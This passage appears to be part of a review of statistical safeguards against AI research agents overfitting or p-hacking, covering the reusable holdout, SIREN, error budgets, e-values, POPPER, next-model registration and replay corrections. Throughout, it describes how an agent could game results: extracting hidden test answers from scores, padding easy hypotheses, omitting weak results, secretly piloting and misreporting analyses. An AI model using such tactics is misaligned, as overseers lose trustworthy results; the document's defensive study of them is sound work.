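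Chen and colleagues also kept track of what they had used each test for. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as a final test of the chosen method. For the final test they used Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model, and they did not use its results to select anything. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every comparison in the audit. Chen and colleagues are less sure about their finding that the agents beat human researchers, partly because the agents' score came from the best of about 150 methods. If those methods were all equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

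Confirmation can still fail if the fresh questions share a flaw with the old ones. One of the agents in the earlier study by Wen and colleagues found that the most frequent answer to a maths problem was often correct, so it could judge answers without the reasoning the task was meant to test. Methods that exploited such patterns also did well on harder questions the researchers had held back. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend confirming results on entirely new datasets.

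An agent can also ask for another confirmation whenever one fails. If it tests 20 useless changes this way, the chance of at least one significant drop is back to 40%. The developer can limit the effect of repeated queries on the test set, or set an error budget for the whole series of confirmations.

### The reusable holdout

An agent can overfit to hidden questions using only the scores. Suppose it must answer 1,000 hidden yes-or-no questions, and a server reports the accuracy of each submission. The agent submits 100 sets of random guesses, flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote across all the sets. The resulting answers will score about 60% on those questions, but the same method would score 50% on new ones.

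In 2015, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* that limits how much each score reveals. The agent has an open set of questions with answers, and the server holds a hidden set from the same population. For each submission, the server does the following:

1. It calculates the scores on both sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 7 points, it returns the score on the open set. The agent could have calculated this itself, so it learns almost nothing about the hidden questions.
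2. If the scores differ by more than the threshold, the server returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
3. When the budget runs out, the server stops answering.

The server also adds noise to the threshold so the agent can't learn its exact value. Random guesses score close to 50% on both sets, so the agent in the example would almost always get open-set scores. Its majority vote would then score about 60% on the open questions and 50% on the hidden ones. That gap would usually exceed the threshold, so the server would return a score near 50%.

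The number of queries that the server can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few queries exceed the threshold. But the method doesn't detect overfitting smaller than the threshold. A 7-point threshold would be useless for checking a 5-point drop in deception, and a smaller threshold needs a larger hidden set. The method seems best suited to long searches with thousands of hidden questions, followed by a separate confirmation run for the final claim.

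### Correcting the score of a tuned prompt

When an agent tries many prompts on a benchmark and reports the best, the winner's score is too high. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN. After the search ends, the experimenter freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a separate set of questions. SIREN randomly splits these questions in half, uses one half to give each prompt a weight, and calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. It does this for ten random splits and averages the results. Its confidence interval accounts for each question's effect on both the weights and the scores.

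Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions, using two prompt-search methods. Scoring the top prompt on the questions used to choose it gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's were within 0.2 points. In one maths comparison with the model Yi-1.5, the top prompt's score made tuning look 1.8 points better than the default prompt, although the reference value for tuning was 0.3 points worse than the default.

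This comparison favors SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. Those weights are almost equal under the settings in these experiments. If five prompts have true accuracies of 30%, 32%, 34%, 36% and 38%, SIREN's target is about 34.1%, just above their plain average of 34%. A developer would normally deploy the best prompt and want to know how well it performs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences from the reference can come from the choice of target as well as from error.

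That developer could more simply choose a prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. SIREN makes more sense for someone who will spread use across the shortlist, or who sets the weights to favour the best prompt more strongly. Its guarantee is also conditional on the finished search, so it doesn't show how well another search would do.

### Error budgets over a series of experiments

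An agent may run dozens of legitimate experiments, each with fresh data and its own plan. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive across 20 confirmation runs, the Bonferroni correction limits each run to a 0.25% chance. Detecting the 5-point drop in deception then takes about 1,720 questions per model instead of 903. If the number of experiments isn't known, the developer can decide beforehand to give each successive experiment a smaller share of the 5%, as with the rounds of a self-improving program.

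*Online false-discovery control* is less strict. Like the Benjamini–Hochberg method, it limits the expected share of false findings, but it handles experiments one at a time and loosens the threshold after each discovery. In one simple version, called LOND, the threshold for experiment i is

α_i = α × γ_i × (D + 1)

Here D is the number of discoveries so far, and the γ_i are fixed shares that sum to 1. With α = 5% and γ_i = 1/(i(i + 1)), the first threshold is 2.5%. The tenth is 0.045% after no discoveries and 0.14% after two. The basic guarantee requires independent tests, so two experiments shouldn't reuse the same answers.

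An agent could exploit this rule by testing things that are obviously true. If its first nine experiments confirm that models trained to lie do lie more, the threshold for the tenth is ten times looser. The share of false findings would stay within the limit, but they would be concentrated among the findings that matter. The developer should therefore decide which hypotheses count towards the budget.

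When several experiments test the same hypothesis, the agent can combine them using *e-values*. An e-value is like the gambler's wealth after one set of bets. There are two main ways to combine them:

- Multiplying them is valid if each has an expected value of at most 1 given everything seen before it. Fresh data for each experiment usually ensures this. The agent can then stop after any experiment.
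- Averaging them is valid even if they depend on one another, but the number of experiments or their weights must be fixed in advance.

E-values of 4 and 5 have a product of 20, which is significant at the 5% level, but an average of 4.5, which is not. Multiplying e-values without new data can produce many false positives. Suppose that when there is no real effect, a test gives an e-value of 5 one time in five and 0 otherwise. Running it twice on independent data gives a product of 25 in 4% of cases, but an agent that analyses the same data twice and multiplies the results gets 25 in 20% of cases. Averaging the results in those cases would give 5, which is not significant.

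With either method, an error budget depends on a complete log of results, because an agent that leaves out experiments with low e-values can make the product or the average arbitrarily large.

### POPPER: agents that design successive tests

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that multiplies e-values from tests designed by agents. One agent proposes a test of something that the hypothesis implies, seeing the names of the available variables but not the data. A language model checks that the test is relevant. Another agent runs it and calculates a p-value, which POPPER converts to an e-value. In the paper's worked example, the conversion is

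e = 0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, because the conversion gives up some statistical power so that testing can stop at any time. POPPER allows a 10% false-positive rate, so it accepts the hypothesis once the product of the e-values reaches 10.

In the example, POPPER tests whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates an immune protein. The first test has a p-value of 1, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second has a p-value of 0.0088, which raises the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third has no result, and the fourth has a p-value of 0.00047, which brings the reported product to 30.78. The product equals 30.78 only if the third test also counted as 0.5. Counting it that way is sensible, because otherwise an agent could discard an unfavourable test by calling it a failure.

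The false-positive guarantee has three conditions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must be true too. Each e-value must be valid given the data already used. The decision to stop must depend only on past results. The relevance check is meant to ensure the first condition. In a study of whether new training reduces deception, for instance, an agent might test whether the training made answers shorter. The training could do that without reducing deception, so a significant result would not be evidence for the main claim.

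Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling columns in real datasets, so that no effect remained. They used hypotheses from published research in several fields and hypotheses about genes that regulate two immune proteins, interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma:

| Method | Published research | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER, false positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
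| No relevance check, false positives | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values, false positives | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER, power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER's error rates stay close to its 10% limit, and the relevance check clearly matters, but the conditions behind that limit probably don't hold. If the p-values were valid and independent, the conversion above would give at most about a 1.5% chance of ever reaching 10 in three tests and 3.5% in five, the maximum numbers allowed in these experiments. The measured rates are several times higher, so some of the agents' tests were probably invalid. The conversion seems to have been conservative enough to keep the error rates near the limit anyway.

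A weaker agent can use up that margin. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the false-positive rate was 23% on published research and 78% on interleukin-2. Misinterpreting a p-value was the most common cause of the failures that Huang and colleagues analysed. These models are old, and current agents would probably make fewer such mistakes. Still, the mathematics can't protect a developer from an agent that calculates its p-values incorrectly.

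### Registering the test before the model exists

An agent can secretly try an experiment on any model it can already use. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the whole experiment and a rule for which future models are eligible, then running the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards.

They tested this with 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. One task was to classify peer reviews from 2020, which they assumed people had written, as human or AI-generated. The other was the food-diary comparison, in which neither day had fewer calories on average. They called a configuration "hacked" if it passed their threshold for a false effect. Hacks failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. In their own registered test, on a model released after they had fixed the plan, six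 of seven hacks failed to carry over. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

The diary result is weak evidence about whether hacks transfer between models. In the full results, 44 of 184 valid diary scores (24%) counted as hacks. After a hack on one model, the same configuration had a 27% chance of producing one on the next model. Because these rates are almost the same, most of the diary "hacks" were probably noise around a lenient threshold, and a fresh run on the same model might have blocked about as many. The reviews give better evidence, because only 23 of 197 scores (12%) counted as hacks but 26% of hacks carried over. Some configurations therefore seem to have had a real and lasting effect.

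Thomas and colleagues also tried two strategies for choosing the most promising configuration to register, but at least 60% of hacks still failed to carry over. Waiting for a new model isn't enough without registration, because four of the six later models could be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. The wait is short, with a median of ten days for someone registering on a random day during the study.

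The method suits claims about language models in general, such as "models deceive more when the truth would expose their own mistake", but not decisions about one particular model. A developer can't find out whether new-0503 is safe to release by testing a different company's next model. If a result fails to replicate, it may have been false, or the models may just differ.

A developer could still use the idea for part of that experiment. If the agent may have kept rewording the grader's prompt until the results looked good, the developer could register the prompt and regrade the saved answers with the next eligible grading model. To test a claim about a training method, the developer could apply the method to the next base model. Both checks would test whether the result depends on a model that the agent had already tried.

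### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

Sometimes no fresh data are available, for example when an agent analyses records of past incidents. Gunsilius and colleagues propose correcting the p-value by rerunning the agent itself. The method works in four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with p-value p.
2. The researcher draws many random subsets of the data and runs the agent's code on each. A subset is "favourable" if the code gives a p-value of at most p.
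3. A fresh copy of the agent gets each subset with the original prompt and chooses its own analysis. The researcher records how often it chooses the original one.
4. If a₁ is the share of favourable subsets on which it does so, and a₀ is the share of the others, the corrected p-value is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

If there is no effect, a share p of datasets would give a p-value this low by chance. The formula calculates that share only among the datasets where the agent would have chosen this analysis. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same.

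In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna's p-value was 0.0252. Since a₁ was 12.6% and a₀ was 7.2%, the corrected p-value was 0.043. With about 3,000 replays, the upper confidence limit for the corrected value was 0.052, so the result wasn't significant under Gunsilius and colleagues' cautious rule. In the study of immigration and welfare, the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030 and stayed significant under the same rule.

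The correction worked well when there was no effect to find. Luna's rate of significant findings fell from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated employment trials, with 640 replays per result, and from 97% to 5.9% on the data from real experiments, with 240 replays per result.

The correction lowers power. In simulations where the programme raised employment by 6.2 points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time and the corrected test 49% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%. An agent that searches widely may also never choose the same analysis again, in which case the method gives no estimate and treats the result as non-significant. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials where the programme had no effect.

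The method requires independent units of data, so related questions must stay together when the researcher draws subsets. It also assumes that favourable results influence the agent about as much on small subsets as on the full data, and that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data. If the user rewords the prompt after a disappointing answer, replaying the final prompt doesn't reproduce the search.

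Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent correctly reports which analysis it ran and whether two analyses match, which they call "trust your agent". They had a stronger model check the matches in the minimum-wage study, which helps with honest mistakes. But the assumption is hard to rely on in safety research, where the agent's honesty may be in doubt. Replaying also can't recover runs that the agent discarded before producing the dataset, so it addresses specification search but not selective rerunning.

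### Comparing cost and coverage

| Safeguard | What it handles | What can defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External log | Hidden reruns and discarded data | Model access outside the server | Storage and someone to check it |
| Submission cap | Extraction of test answers, some lucky scores | Careful use of the permitted submissions | Slower research |
| Fresh confirmation run | Any search that ended before the run | Repeated confirmations, shared flaws in the questions | About 900 new questions per model in the deception example |
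| Reusable holdout | Overfitting through many scored queries | Overfitting too small to pass the threshold | A large hidden set |
| SIREN | Bias from choosing among tuned prompts | A different target from the one the developer cares about | A separate set of questions for the whole shortlist |
| Error budget | False positives over a series of tests | Unreported experiments | Larger samples |
| POPPER's e-values | Stopping after any number of tests | Irrelevant tests and invalid p-values | Stronger evidence needed for each finding |
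| Next-model test | Secret pilots on existing models | Configurations that affect many models | A wait, and a result about a different model |
| Replay | Choice of analysis on a fixed dataset | Misreported analyses, discarded runs | Hundreds or thousands of agent sessions |

When new answers are cheap, as in the deception test, an external log and a fresh confirmation run seem to give the most protection for the money. The developer should count every confirmation run against an error budget. Replay costs far more and usually has less power than a test planned in advance, so it makes most sense when nobody can collect the data again.
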